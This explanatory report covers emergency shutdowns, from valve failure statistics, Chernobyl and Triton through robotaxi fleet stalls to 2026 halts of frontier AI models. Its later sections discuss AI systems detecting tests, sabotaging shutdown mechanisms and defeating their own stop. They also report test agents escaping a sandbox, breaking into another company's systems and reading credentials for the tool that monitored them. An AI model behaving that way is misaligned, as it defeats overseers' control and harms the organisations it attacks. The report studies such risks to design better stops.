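0.000001 × 8,760 ÷ 2 ≈ 0.0044

The chain would fail about once in 230 attempts, which puts it in level 2. If the process left its safe limits once every ten years, the shutdown would fail to prevent an accident about once in 2,300 years, compared with once a century for an operator who failed one time in ten.

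Lundteigen and Rausand point out that the PFD is also the average share of time the system is out of action. Here that is about 38 hours a year. Most years would have no failure, but when a test did find one, the plant would have been running without protection for about six months on average.

### Why a second valve helps less than expected

One improvement is to add a second chain, so that either one can stop the plant. If the two chains always failed independently, the PFD would be (λT)²/3, which is about 0.000026, or one failure in 39,000 attempts.

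But some failures affect both chains. The same fluid may corrode both valves, or a technician may set both sensors wrongly on the same visit. Engineers use β for the share of failures that have a shared cause. With the method that Lundteigen and Rausand set out, the formula for two chains becomes

PFD ≈ ((1 − β)λT)² / 3 + βλT / 2

The first term is the chance that both chains have failed separately, and the second is the chance that a shared cause has disabled them together. If β is 10%:

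(0.9 × 0.00876)² ÷ 3 + 0.1 × 0.00876 ÷ 2 ≈ 0.00002 + 0.00044 = 0.00046

That is one failure in about 2,200 attempts, which reaches level 3. This is nearly ten times better than a single chain but 18 times worse than two fully independent ones. Shared causes account for about 95% of the remaining risk, so a third identical chain would lower the PFD only to 0.00044. A different kind of protection, such as a mechanical relief valve, would probably help more.

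β is hard to estimate. Hauge, Hoem and colleagues (2015), in *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems*, reviewed some 12,000 maintenance notifications from six oil and gas installations. They suggest a β of 11% to 20%, depending on the equipment, compared with 5% to 7% in the industry's data handbook, and warn that earlier reliability predictions may have been too optimistic. For shutdown valves their figure is 12% instead of 5%, which in the example above would raise the PFD from 0.00024 to 0.00055. For certain types of equipment, some installations had no shared failures while others had far too many, so the new averages could be wrong for a particular plant.

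### Tests and repairs

The calculation also assumes that the plant does the tests. If nobody tested the single chain for ten years, its average PFD over that time would be about 0.044, or one failure in 23 attempts. HSE also wants plants to test the whole chain under the conditions it would meet in an emergency. A valve that closes in an idle pipe may not close against full pressure.

Repairs can leave a plant exposed too. Lundteigen and Rausand describe a case with two chains, no shared causes of failure and repairs that take a month. If the owner switches off both chains for each repair and keeps the plant running, the PFD rises from 0.000026 to about 0.0015. Almost all the risk then comes from periods when the plant is known to have no protection. The owner could avoid this risk by stopping production during repairs, but that costs money and, for an essential service, means an interruption.

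### Chernobyl: a shutdown that added power

A low PFD means that the stop will probably work as designed, but not that the design is right. The best-known example of a badly designed stop comes from a nuclear reactor. On 26 April 1986, during a test at the Chernobyl power station in Soviet Ukraine, an operator pressed the emergency shutdown button, and the shutdown probably raised the reactor's power for several seconds.

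A reactor's control rods absorb neutrons, the particles that sustain the nuclear chain reaction, so inserting the rods should slow the reaction. At Chernobyl, most rods had a length of graphite attached below the absorbing part. When a rod was fully withdrawn, its graphite sat in the middle of the reactor, with 1.25 metres of water beneath it. Water absorbs more neutrons than graphite does, so when the rod started down and the graphite pushed this water out of the bottom of the channel, the reaction there sped up. The operators had withdrawn almost all the rods, and fully inserting them took 18 seconds.

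According to the World Nuclear Association's *Sequence of Events*, the operator at Chernobyl pressed the emergency shutdown button at 01:23:40. The reactor had been producing about 200 megawatts of heat when the test began. Three seconds after the button was pressed, power had passed 530 megawatts and was still rising. Fuel channels burst, and the pressure lifted the reactor's cover plate, which jammed the control rods about halfway in.

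IAEA's *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), a report by the international nuclear agency's safety advisers, calls the effect of the control rods "probably a decisive contributory factor". The advisers were not certain what started the power surge. The cooling pumps were also slowing down, which let more water boil, and boiling could raise the power in this type of reactor. Nuclear Engineering International describes the cause as still a matter of some debate. The advisers argued that it hardly matters which effect came last, because the rods had a defect that could have destroyed the reactor.

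Engineers had already found this defect in late 1983, during start-up tests at the Ignalina plant in Lithuania and at the Chernobyl reactor that later exploded. The chief designer told other plants about it and promised changes, but did not make them. Many people apparently believed the dangerous conditions would never arise. Within a few years of the accident, engineers had developed and installed a fast shutdown system that inserted its rods in 2.5 seconds. So regular testing is not enough if nobody has to act on the results.

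The reactor also lacked the separation between control and shutdown systems that HSE wants in a chemical plant. Operators used the same system of rods to adjust the power from minute to minute and to shut the reactor down, so their adjustments could leave the rods badly placed for an emergency. A Soviet commission, whose report the IAEA reprinted, found that the designers had given priority to the electricity supply. These power stations supplied a large share of their grids, and a sudden shutdown would have been disruptive, so the designers made the emergency system reduce power gradually in most kinds of accident. Anyone who designs a stop for an essential service will face the same pressure to keep the service running.

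### Triton: an attack on the stop itself

In 2017 hackers got malicious software, later named Triton, into the safety controllers of a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia. These controllers were the logic solvers of the plant's shutdown system, and the software was meant to disable that system while everything appeared normal. The FBI's *TRITON Malware Remains Threat to Global Critical Infrastructure Industrial Control Systems (ICS)* (2022) attributes the attack to a Russian state research institute. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Four Russian Government Employees Charged in Two Historical Hacking Campaigns* describes an indictment of one of the institute's employees, which alleges that the conspirators wanted to be able to damage the plant and injure people nearby.

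The attackers' software failed because it had bugs. Several controllers detected an anomaly and put the plant into a safe state. The indictment lists two automatic shutdowns, and the FBI dates the attacks to June and August. The first shutdown evidently did not end the intrusion. Investigators eventually found the software, but the attackers later got back into the plant's files to learn how the plant had responded.

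The attack is good evidence for fail-safe design, because the controllers stopped the plant when they developed an internal fault that nobody had planned for. The outcome was also lucky, since better-written malware might have stayed hidden until the plant needed its shutdown system.

Deliberate attacks do not fit the formula for probability of failure on demand (PFD). Unlike corrosion, an attacker can deliberately target every channel at once. Two controllers of the same model, running the same software, would then offer little more protection than one. The attacker can also disable the shutdown system and then cause the emergency it was meant to handle.

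### What carries over to AI-run services

An AI system that runs a service is comparable to a chemical plant's control system. HSE's approach would treat the AI as a possible cause of an accident and give it no part in its own shutdown. For example, if an AI set the speed of a city's water pumps, separate hardware with its own sensors in the pipes could stop a pump at a fixed pressure, whatever the AI reported. In guidance old enough to mention floppy disks, HSE already classes a learning system in direct control of a process as novel and asks for a risk assessment.

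Fail-safe defaults carry over less completely. The AI's access to the pumps could expire every hour unless a supervisor renewed it, so the AI would lose control if it lost contact with its supervisors. But a false stop at the waterworks could leave homes and hospitals without water, while in a chemical plant the owner mostly loses some production. The waterworks would therefore have to default to handing the pumps over to simpler controls or human operators that were ready to take over. Somebody must also close the tasks the AI has left unfinished, which Perez compares to shutting down a process plant in sequence.

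The practice of regular testing carries over well to AI-run services. Unless staff sometimes actually stop the AI, they will not know whether the stop works or whether the service can run without the AI. A service that cannot cope with a planned stop on a quiet night will probably cope worse with an emergency. But an AI system, unlike a valve, might be able to tell a test from a real shutdown. Perez notes that models in shutdown experiments often suspect they are being tested. A successful test is therefore weaker evidence about an AI than about a valve, although it is still good evidence about the switches and the staff.

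These failure figures do not carry over to an AI that might act against its own stop. The rate λ describes faults such as wear and corrosion, which arise regardless of when the plant needs its shutdown system. Lundteigen and Rausand recommend the PFD for safety systems that operate independently of the control system. An AI that can tamper with its stop, or choose when to misbehave, removes that independence. The single chain in the example was out of action for an average of 38 hours a year, so it would be broken in 0.44% of emergencies that occurred at random moments. An AI that could detect the fault could wait until the chain was broken before misbehaving.

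Some models have sabotaged shutdown mechanisms in experiments, so this is more than a theoretical worry, but nobody knows how likely it is in a real service. Even a small chance would swamp the engineers' figures. Let *q* be the chance that the AI has found a way to defeat the stop when someone tries to use it. For the two-chain system:

chance of failure ≈ q + (1 − q) × 0.00046

If *q* is 1%, the result is about 0.0105, or one failure in about 95 attempts. The system drops from level 3 to level 1, and adding a third or fourth identical chain would barely help. Engineers estimate λ by counting failures in thousands of similar valves over many years. No one can estimate *q* this way, because an AI model may change with every update, and a model that has never resisted may never have been in a situation that would lead it to resist.

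The best response is probably to make *q* small by keeping the stop out of the AI's reach. After Triton, the FBI advised plants to put safety systems on isolated networks and keep the controllers in locked cabinets. The engineers' failure rates still apply to a circuit breaker that has no connection to the AI. But if the breaker does not trip automatically, someone has to decide to open it, and an AI that controlled the operators' screens could hide any reason for a shutdown, as Triton's makers intended to do.

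## San Francisco, December 2025: when stopping robotaxis blocked the streets

A stop can work as designed on every machine and still do harm because too many machines stop at once. On Saturday 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark. Driverless taxis run by Waymo, a sister company of Google, halted at junctions and in traffic lanes to wait for human advice. A single car can usually do this without much trouble, but that day stalled Waymos held up an ambulance, two fire crews and at least seven buses or trams.

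### From noon to the suspension

Waymo (2026) later gave a rough chronology to the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which licenses robotaxi services. The city's times come from *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), which the agency also filed on behalf of the emergency services. *CA* (2026), which Mass Transit reprinted from the San Francisco Chronicle, adds the mayor's text messages.

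| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| Noon | The first traffic lights fail. For several hours Waymo's cars have little trouble crossing dark junctions. |
| 2:20 p.m. | Firefighters reach the substation and have to move a Waymo that is blocking traffic. |
| About 3 p.m. | Waymo starts calling some cars back to the depot because its own facilities have lost power. |
| 4 p.m. | Waymo tells the Chronicle that it is still serving the city. |
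| About 5 p.m. | The cars' requests for advice rise far above normal, and answers slow down. |
| 5:14 p.m. | An ambulance sets out. A stalled Waymo stops it on the way. |
| 5:43 p.m. | Dispatchers ask Waymo to remove a car that is blocking a fire crew. Ten minutes later they are still on hold. |
| 5:46 p.m. | The mayor texts Waymo's co-chief executive about a car blocking a fire engine on the same street. |
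| 5:55 p.m. | Waymo suspends the service. |

Streets remained blocked for some time after the suspension. The city received most of its reports of stalled cars between 6 and 8 p.m., and at 8:24 the co-chief executive texted the mayor that all the locations were clear. Service resumed the next day.

At a city hearing in March 2026, Waymo said it had not suspended the service earlier because its protocol was to get passengers to their destinations. It also said the electricity company's estimates of when power would return had been too optimistic, The Voice of San Francisco reported.

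### Why the cars waited

Waymo's cars can treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). But sometimes a car sends a request to a remote assistant to confirm that it is safe to go, and waits until someone answers. The assistant, who does not steer, sends advice that the car normally follows, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). Waymo had introduced these checks as a precaution when its fleet was much smaller.

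By evening, the cars were sending more requests for help than the staff could answer. According to KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026), Waymo had 70 remote assistants for about 3,000 cars nationwide, or about one assistant for every 43 cars. If some assistants were off shift, those on duty had more cars each.

The blackout also knocked out mobile networks, and several experts first suspected that the cars had lost contact with the assistants. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith suggested that the cars might instead have rejected the advice they received, or that Waymo might have managed the queue of requests badly. Waymo later blamed the backlog and did not mention lost connections. A surge of requests could reach the assistants only if many cars were still connected, so overload is probably the main explanation, though weak signals may have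 prolonged some of the stops.

### What the figure of 1,500 counts

SFCTA, the county transportation authority, wrote in its summary of the hearing that over 1,500 Waymo robotaxis had stalled, and KQED gave the same number. Both seem to have misread Waymo's filing, which reports 1,593 *stoppage events* among the 829 cars that spent some time in the blackout area between noon and 11 p.m. The regulator defines a stoppage event as a stop of at least two minutes in which the car cannot proceed without outside help, so a single car could account for several events.

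The figure also includes stops unrelated to dark traffic lights, such as cars stuck behind other vehicles, so Waymo argues that it does not measure the effect on traffic. That is fair, but the company has not released the stops' durations and locations, which would give a better measure. It at first refused to release even the total, calling it a trade secret.

More than 96% of the stops ended with the car driving on by itself. In the other stops, about 64, someone had to retrieve the car, which roughly matches the "at least 63" in SFCTA's summary. Waymo told KQED that its crews or tow trucks had retrieved 62 cars and first responders had moved two, but the city recorded at least four incidents in which first responders moved stalled cars. Some of the retrieved cars were parked out of traffic, so 64 is not a count of blocked roads.

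### The ambulance and the hotline

The ambulance arrived 40 minutes late. Staff first called Waymo's hotline for first responders at 5:28 p.m., and called again 27 minutes later to ask when someone would come. Between about 3 and 8 p.m., dispatchers made 31 calls to the hotline, totaling two hours and 36 minutes. They spent most of that time on hold, and one call lasted 53 minutes. The dispatchers were already handling about 40% more emergency calls than on an average day, the large majority of them unrelated to robotaxis.

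The city identified 42 incidents involving driverless cars that afternoon and evening, compared with six on the previous Saturday. It thinks this is an undercount because its staff were too busy to write reports. It also concedes that it cannot easily distinguish harm caused by the cars from harm caused by the blackout.

Waymo had some warning that its hotline could fail. During an earlier emergency, on 8 June 2025, dispatchers called the hotline five times without an effective response, and Waymo addressed the problem only after a text from the mayor.

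### How a queue gets out of hand

Suppose that a company has 20 remote assistants on duty and each request takes one minute, so they can answer 20 a minute. (All the numbers in this example are invented.) On an ordinary day, 12 requests arrive each minute and cars rarely wait long. In a blackout, 30 arrive each minute, so the queue grows by

30 − 20 = 10 cars a minute.

After four minutes, 40 cars are waiting, and the next car to join the queue will wait two minutes before anyone looks at its request. After half an hour, 300 are waiting, and the wait is 15 minutes.

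The company then suspends the service. Cars still have to drive home through dark junctions, so suppose that ten requests a minute keep arriving. The queue now shrinks by ten a minute and takes another half an hour to clear. Had the company acted after ten minutes, the result would have been very different:

| Service suspended after | Longest queue | Time to clear it | Total waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
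| 10 minutes | 100 cars | 10 minutes | 1,000 car-minutes |
| 30 minutes | 300 cars | 30 minutes | 9,000 car-minutes |

Waiting three times as long to suspend the service causes nine times as much delay, because the queue is longer and also lasts longer.

The example leaves out some things that would matter on a real street. A waiting car sends no new requests, which slows the growth of the queue. But stalled cars create jams that other cars have trouble navigating. Smith noticed robotaxis blocking other robotaxis in the pictures from San Francisco, so staff might have to free particular cars first. If they answered requests in order of arrival, a whole street could stay stuck behind one car near the back of the queue.

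### Whether management or software failed

Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune this was an "operational management failure" and did not appear to be a failure of the cars' software. Waymo could not help so many cars at once, and he thought it should have suspended service as soon as they began having trouble. The queue example supports his point about timing. Waymo suspended service almost an hour after requests surged, according to its own chronology.

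But the software and the staffing are hard to separate, since the software determines how often a car requests help. If the cars in the example had made half as many requests, 15 a minute would have arrived, and the same 20 people could have kept up. Waymo has mainly tried to fix the problem by reducing requests. It can now mark a region as blacked out, so that cars there register dark signals as part of the outage and request help less often. It has also added an alert for sudden rises in requests about dark signals. Waymo told the March hearing that it had improved hotline training and staffing for major incidents, but would not say how many people it had added.

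William Riggs, an engineering professor at the University of San Francisco, thinks the cars could have avoided the jams if Waymo had let them proceed without a person's extra check. That might have worked, but more cars would have crossed dark junctions without that check. The 7,000 successful crossings suggest that the risk is small, though a person had confirmed some of them.

Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, wants the federal government to require backup remote staff for catastrophic failures, according to Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026). This would be expensive if the extra staff sat idle most days. They also couldn't help cars that had lost their connection, which may be what happened in Wuhan, China, three months later.

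### Wuhan, March 2026

On the evening of 31 March 2026, at least 100 robotaxis from the Chinese technology company Baidu's Apollo Go service stopped on the streets of Wuhan. Caixin Global (2026) reported that police began receiving calls at 8:57 p.m. and found no injuries. Some of the cars stopped on overpasses and elevated roads, trapping passengers for up to two hours, according to Gioino (2026).

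*Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* (Wang, 2026) includes one passenger's account of his car stopping abruptly on an elevated ring road. Nobody at customer service answered. About half an hour later, he heard a recorded message giving a "network issue" as the cause. He could open the doors, but traffic was passing too close for him to get out. The car left the main carriageway only after the in-car emergency system responded.

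Police blamed a suspected system failure, and four weeks later Baidu had not commented on the cause. Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, thought it more likely that the cars had lost communication with Baidu's central systems than that the driving software had failed. Analysts cited by TechNode (2026) suggested that lost communication or a software flaw had triggered a "safe stop" in each car, and that the mechanism might not account for the effect on traffic when many cars stop at once.

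If they are right, Wuhan is a more worrying case than San Francisco, because Waymo could still tell its fleet to pull over, while an operator that has lost contact with its cars cannot. The cars would need to be programmed in advance to do something better than stop in the lane when they lose contact. Zhu said they should ideally pull over to the roadside.

### What regulators have done

China suspended new permits for driverless cars after the Wuhan outage, as The Star's *China suspends autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage* (2026) reported. It has since resumed issuing them in some cities, according to AutoTechInsight's *Mainland China resumes issuing robo-taxi permits after safety review*.

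San Francisco cannot regulate robotaxis itself because California does. The California DMV adopted new rules on 28 April 2026, described in its *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). Companies must answer first responders within 30 seconds. Local emergency officials can declare an area off limits, and the company then has two minutes to direct its cars to leave. The DMV can also limit the size of a company's fleet when public safety requires it. The emergency provisions took effect on 1 July, according to Digital Policy Alert (2026).

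The 30-second rule would have saved dispatchers a lot of time on hold and might have let Waymo free the car in front of the ambulance sooner, but it does not ensure that anyone can move the car. A two-minute order is also much harder to follow across a third of a city than around one burning building.

San Francisco had also asked for each company to have an emergency plan that grows with its fleet, and to test that plan in exercises with the city. The CPUC has not yet required this. CPUC's *Track 1A Decision* (2026), a proposal dated 4 September, covers issues including exemptions, permits and airports, but not disaster planning. In August, the CPUC staff's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026) approved Waymo's updated passenger safety plan for a larger service area. Waymo now has more than 4,000 cars in 15 American cities, up from about 2,500 at the time of the blackout,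 according to GSMinfo's *Згасли світлофори — і роботаксі завмерли*, a Ukrainian summary of an investigation by the magazine Fast Company.

### Somewhere for the cars to go

A single robotaxi that stops with its hazard lights on is close to a safe state because other drivers can steer around it, but if several hundred stop, there may be no way around them. Stopping a whole fleet safely therefore requires parking spaces and a route to them that stalled cars have not blocked.

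Depots help less than one might expect. If a company had three, and each could take in two cars a minute, 800 cars would need

800 ÷ (3 × 2) ≈ 133 minutes

to get off the streets, even with no traffic. Waymo's facilities had also lost power, so the blackout affected the junctions and the refuge at the same time. In a chemical plant, engineers would call this a shared cause of failure. Waymo told its cars to pull over and park where they could, then brought them back in waves. Even parked cars may not be able to wait for long if they are stuck in traffic with a low battery. After the Fourth of July holiday in 2026, Clark (2026), in *Fourth Of July Gridlock Killed Waymo's High-Tech Self-Driving Cars*, described Waymos running out of charge in a jam.

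The blackout also suggests what a strike by the remote assistants would do. Like the control-room staff on a driverless metro line, they are a small group on whom a whole fleet depends, although most trips never need them. If they all walked out on an ordinary day, each taxi would probably keep running until it needed their help, then stop where it was. A striking taxi driver can leave the cab at home, but remote assistants who wanted to halt the service without blocking an ambulance would have to keep enough colleagues at work to bring the cars in.

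## Frontier AI models halted in June and July 2026

Waymo owned the cars it had to stop, but with many AI agents, no single company controls the whole system. These agents use a *hosted model*, which runs on the AI company's computers and answers requests over the internet, while the customer's own software acts on the answers.

In June 2026 Anthropic, an American AI company, withdrew its two strongest models from all users within five hours of a government order. In July Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other organisations, shut out intruders that turned out to be AI agents being tested by OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, but the tests continued inside OpenAI for about six more days.

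### Four places to stop an agent

Suppose a grocery chain uses an AI agent to supply its shops. The model, in the AI company's data centre, produces an instruction such as "send 400 crates of milk to the Leeds depot". A program on the grocer's server reads the instruction and logs in to the warehouse system with a *credential*, a password or digital key that proves the program has permission. The warehouse system then books a lorry.

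| Place | Who can stop it | What stops | What may continue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model service | The AI company, or a cloud firm that resells the model | New instructions from that model | Instructions the program already has |
| Agent program | The grocer | Everything that copy of the program does | Copies on other servers, and lorries already booked |
| Credential | Whoever issued it | The program's access to one system | Access through other credentials |
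| Warehouse system | The grocer | All deliveries, including those that people ordered | The agent's other work, such as emails to suppliers |

If the AI company blocks the model while the program has 50 instructions waiting, and the program carries out one every two seconds, the program will keep acting for another 100 seconds. It may also switch automatically to another company's model.

OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, a guide for programmers, describes this gap in a real product. OpenAI's software reviews what agents are doing and can block a conversation that looks dangerous. The review runs alongside the agent, so a harmful action may be complete before the block, which does not undo it. A successful block in OpenAI's records does not confirm that the customer's program has stopped. The customer has to stop the program from sending out actions and from retrying automatically. With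 some types of connection, customers can get a warning but no automatic block.

### 12 June: an order at teatime, offline by ten

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June. It used the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, which only a small group of trusted organisations could use, mainly to defend computer systems. Fable 5 had extra *classifiers*, smaller AI systems that look for dangerous requests. Perez explains that the classifiers diverted requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to a weaker model.

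Three days later the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to immediately bar all foreign nationals from both models, including those living in the United States or working for Anthropic. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it withdrew both models from everyone.

The main account of that day is Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). The time of the order comes from Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Copies of two notices, *We’ve suspended access to Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5* (2026) and *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access* (2026), survive on IsDown, a site that tracks outages. Times are US Eastern.

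| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 June, evening | Amazon tells officials that its researchers have got around some of the safeguards. |
| 12 June, early | Officials spend hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5, and fail. |
| 1 p.m. | Officials phone Anthropic and give it 90 minutes to take both models down, according to a source at the company. |
| 5:21 p.m. | The written order arrives. |
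| 8:50 p.m. | Anthropic posts a notice that it has suspended both models. |
| 9:26 p.m. | Amazon's cloud service says that Anthropic has asked it to revoke access for all users in all regions. |
| About 10 p.m. | Users lose access to Fable 5. |
| 26 June | The government lets Mythos 5 return to selected American organisations. |
| 30 June | The government lifts the controls. |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns worldwide on Anthropic's own services, with other companies' cloud platforms to follow. |

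The shutdown took less than five hours from the written order, but restoring the model took more than two weeks. The shutdown was very fast compared with the strikes and blackouts in earlier sections, given that Anthropic said it had deployed the model to hundreds of millions of people.

The government could not shut the models down itself. It could only tell Anthropic to act, and Anthropic had to ask Amazon to do the same. Anthropic refused when officials first asked, and the reported 90-minute deadline passed with both models still online. It complied once it had a legal order, but objected publicly. It also had commercial reasons to avoid a long fight. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, points out that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public and that open hostility with the administration could interfere.

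OpenAI delayed the full release of its GPT-5.6 model that month at the government's request, without an order, though it too objected to the process. A company abroad, or one with less to lose in Washington, might have acted differently.

### Whether the stop was justified

The order did not explain the danger in detail. Nolan (2026) lists three reported reasons: a warning from Amazon's chief executive, concern about unauthorised Chinese access, and fear of cyberattacks. Officials worried that hostile users could *jailbreak* the models (get around their safeguards with carefully chosen prompts). One official told Axios that the administration did not see other companies' models as national security threats, because they were less capable than Mythos. A source familiar with the government's thinking also blamed Anthropic's attitude, saying none of this would have happened if the company had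 moved to fix the problem or pause access.

Anthropic replied that the jailbreak was narrow and mostly consisted of asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. Amazon's researchers had found several vulnerabilities this way, and in one case Fable 5 wrote code showing how an attacker could exploit the flaw. Anthropic later tested eight other models, some much weaker, and reported that all eight could write the same demonstration. It also argued that no company can make a model completely resistant to jailbreaks, so applying this standard to everyone would halt nearly all new releases.

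If those test results are right, withdrawing Fable 5 did little to protect anyone from this technique. Anthropic ran the tests itself and had an interest in the result, but it had some outside support. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security, read Amazon's report and told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with it. The government may have had better evidence that it kept secret. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) judged the legal authority plausible and the facts murky, which still seems fair.

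The dispute ended with a block on one kind of request in place of the stop on the whole model. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases and sends the request to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. The classifier also blocks harmless requests from programmers more often. Perez notes that access came back in stages as evidence accumulated, and that existing rules on stopping AI almost entirely omit how to restart it.

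Anthropic might have been able to cut off fewer users on the first day if it had prepared. The company couldn't sort its users by nationality in one evening, but two weeks later Mythos 5 became available again to a list of more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. For an essential service, a provider could draw up such a list in advance that includes hospitals and water companies. Rotterdam's lashers made a similar exception when they released nine containers of fish during a strike.

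The order also cut off some of the people best placed to fix the problem. Many of Anthropic's foreign-born staff needed the models for their work, according to Axios, and the order barred them along with everyone else abroad.

### What customers lost

Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that developers found automated work frozen mid-task, and that companies rushed to switch to rival models, including cheaper Chinese ones. The halt also affected users who reached the model through another company. Netlify, which hosts websites and passes its customers' requests on to AI models, announced that every request to Fable 5 was failing, according to a copy of its notice in IsDown's *AI Gateway* (2026). CEPA, a think tank, complained that there had been no warning or transition period, and that those harmed included people defending computers against attack.

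Interrupting a task can be worse than never starting it. In early testing, the payments company Stripe used Fable 5 to overhaul 50 million lines of code in a day. A customer who lost access to the model halfway through a job like that would have to finish it with another model or go back to the old code.

These reports are anecdotes, and none gives the number of customers affected or the amount of work lost. The circumstances were also mild, because Fable 5 had been public for only three days, so few businesses could have come to depend on it, and Anthropic's other models were still available. If a model had directed a power grid for two years and the staff who used to do the work had left, withdrawing it would be much more serious.

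The rush to rival models also shows a weakness of halting AI at the model service. That was the right place to intervene because the government wanted to keep people away from one unusually capable model. But if the danger had come from what a customer's agent was doing, the customer could have switched the agent to another model and kept it running.

### July: who noticed and who stopped it

In July OpenAI was testing its models' hacking ability with some safeguards switched off. The agents escaped their isolated environment and, between 11 and 13 July, broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems. Perez, citing an independent investigation, reports that there were roughly 1,200 agents, 700 of which took part in the attack.

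Hugging Face detected the intrusion and stopped it without knowing where it came from. It could do this because it controlled its own servers and could replace stolen credentials. The Record reports that the company's investigators then tried to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events with leading AI models, and complained that the models' safety filters got in the way. Those filters were also an engineered stop, but one that Hugging Face did not control.

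OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and the company's technical report give the dates when each side learned what had happened.

- On 16 July Hugging Face announced that it had suffered an intrusion.
- On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether its own data was affected.
- On 19 July a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to unusual activity inside its own systems. About five and a half hours later, staff began stopping the tests.
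- On 20 July OpenAI found credentials for Hugging Face among files that the agents had stored, and asked for their replacement. Hugging Face had already replaced some of them after the break-in, so the two companies realised they were probably investigating the same incident.
- On 21 July OpenAI made its involvement public.

Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, calls the exchange about the credentials his favourite detail. The break-in was attributed four days after Hugging Face's announcement and a week after it ended. During that week the agents attacked OpenAI's own internal network. Hugging Face had stopped the attack on its own systems but could not stop the agents at their source.

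OpenAI could have stopped the tests much earlier. On 27 June a monitoring tool detected suspicious activity, and responders traced it to one of the hacking tests. According to OpenAI, its on-call staff advised that "stopping the evaluation run was not required". In early July the agents' activity knocked out an internal service. OpenAI took the service offline, rebuilt it and resumed the tests on 7 July, the day before the agents got out again. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that the company missed several warnings and failed to act on others.

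Completing the shutdown was also slow. On 20 July responders removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created, any of which might have given another agent a way back in. By 23 July staff reported that they had shut down all work involving that family of models. They then found one more version still running and shut it down on 29 July, ten days after the first stops. OpenAI owned the models, the programs and most of the computers involved. A shutdown that required several companies to act would probably have taken longer.

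### Thirty minutes to find a false alarm

OpenAI has since changed its rule for responders, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Automated monitors now check the agents' reasoning and actions, and are meant to send an alert within 30 minutes of detecting something worrying. If an agent has probably crossed a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. They are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish conclusively within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

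In June, responders let the tests run because they saw no need to stop them. Under the new rule, they need a good reason to let a test continue, and knowing which test caused the alarm would not be enough. The same mistake could still happen, because the rule covers only the most serious alerts and somebody has to decide which alerts those are.

Software can also do a lot in an hour. If an agent takes one action every ten seconds, it can take 360 in the hour that the two half-hours allow, and 700 agents can take 252,000. OpenAI believes that its current monitors would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents reached Hugging Face. If so, an hour would have been quick enough. But OpenAI improved those monitors knowing how this incident had unfolded, and the next one may look different.

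The rule suits a test better than an essential service, because pausing a test is cheap. Let *p* be the chance that the alarm is real, *H* the harm that a pause would then prevent, and *C* the cost of pausing. A pause is worthwhile if

p × H > C

Suppose *H* is $10 million. If pausing a test costs $10,000, responders should do it whenever *p* is above 0.1%. If the agent runs a city's water supply and pausing it costs $1 million, *p* has to be above 10%. A responder who still saw a 1% chance of real trouble after half an hour's checking should pause the test but leave the water supply agent running. A good manual fallback would lower *C* and change that answer.

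Pauses also delay research. After the incident, OpenAI stopped some of its training for two weeks, and its largest planned training run was still on hold in mid-August. Monitoring increases the computing needed for the monitored work by about 20%.

OpenAI is also working on a system that would end a test automatically if nobody answered the page. If the responders went on strike today, tests could continue with nobody watching them. With the automatic system, a test would stop at the next serious alert that went unanswered. An operator could build the same feature into an AI-run service, which would let a small group of staff stop it by staying at home, though only once something had gone wrong. The feature would also need to hand the service over to a fallback at the same time, or the public would be left without it.

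### One switch or several

Some models have interfered with their own shutdown in tests, so a stop should not depend on the system's cooperation. The tests do not show how often this happens in use. None of the stops in June and July relied on cooperation. Anthropic cut off access to its models, Hugging Face replaced credentials, and OpenAI ended the programs that were running the agents.

Even so, the safety margin in July was too small. Between the alert on 19 July and the first stops, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool that had raised the alert. OpenAI's timeline records no attempt to use them against the tool, but a chemical plant's engineers would not accept a control system that could obtain the credentials for its own alarm.

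One of the bills that followed in Congress has "kill switch" in its title. Perez thinks the phrase is misleading because no single device can halt everything an agent has started. The phrase also hides the questions that caused most of the trouble in June, such as who may order a stop and what evidence they need.

Perez had two AI models classify some 1,400 reported incidents to see how often anyone stops a harmful AI system. In about 80% of the 1,213 incidents he kept, nobody had stopped the system. When the harm came from information, such as deepfakes or fraud, people could often have intervened, but nobody had clear authority to do so. With vehicles, robots and other systems that act for themselves, the main obstacle was a lack of technical means to stop them. The percentages are rough because they rely on AI classification and reports from a public database, but they suggest that a better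 off switch would solve only part of the problem.

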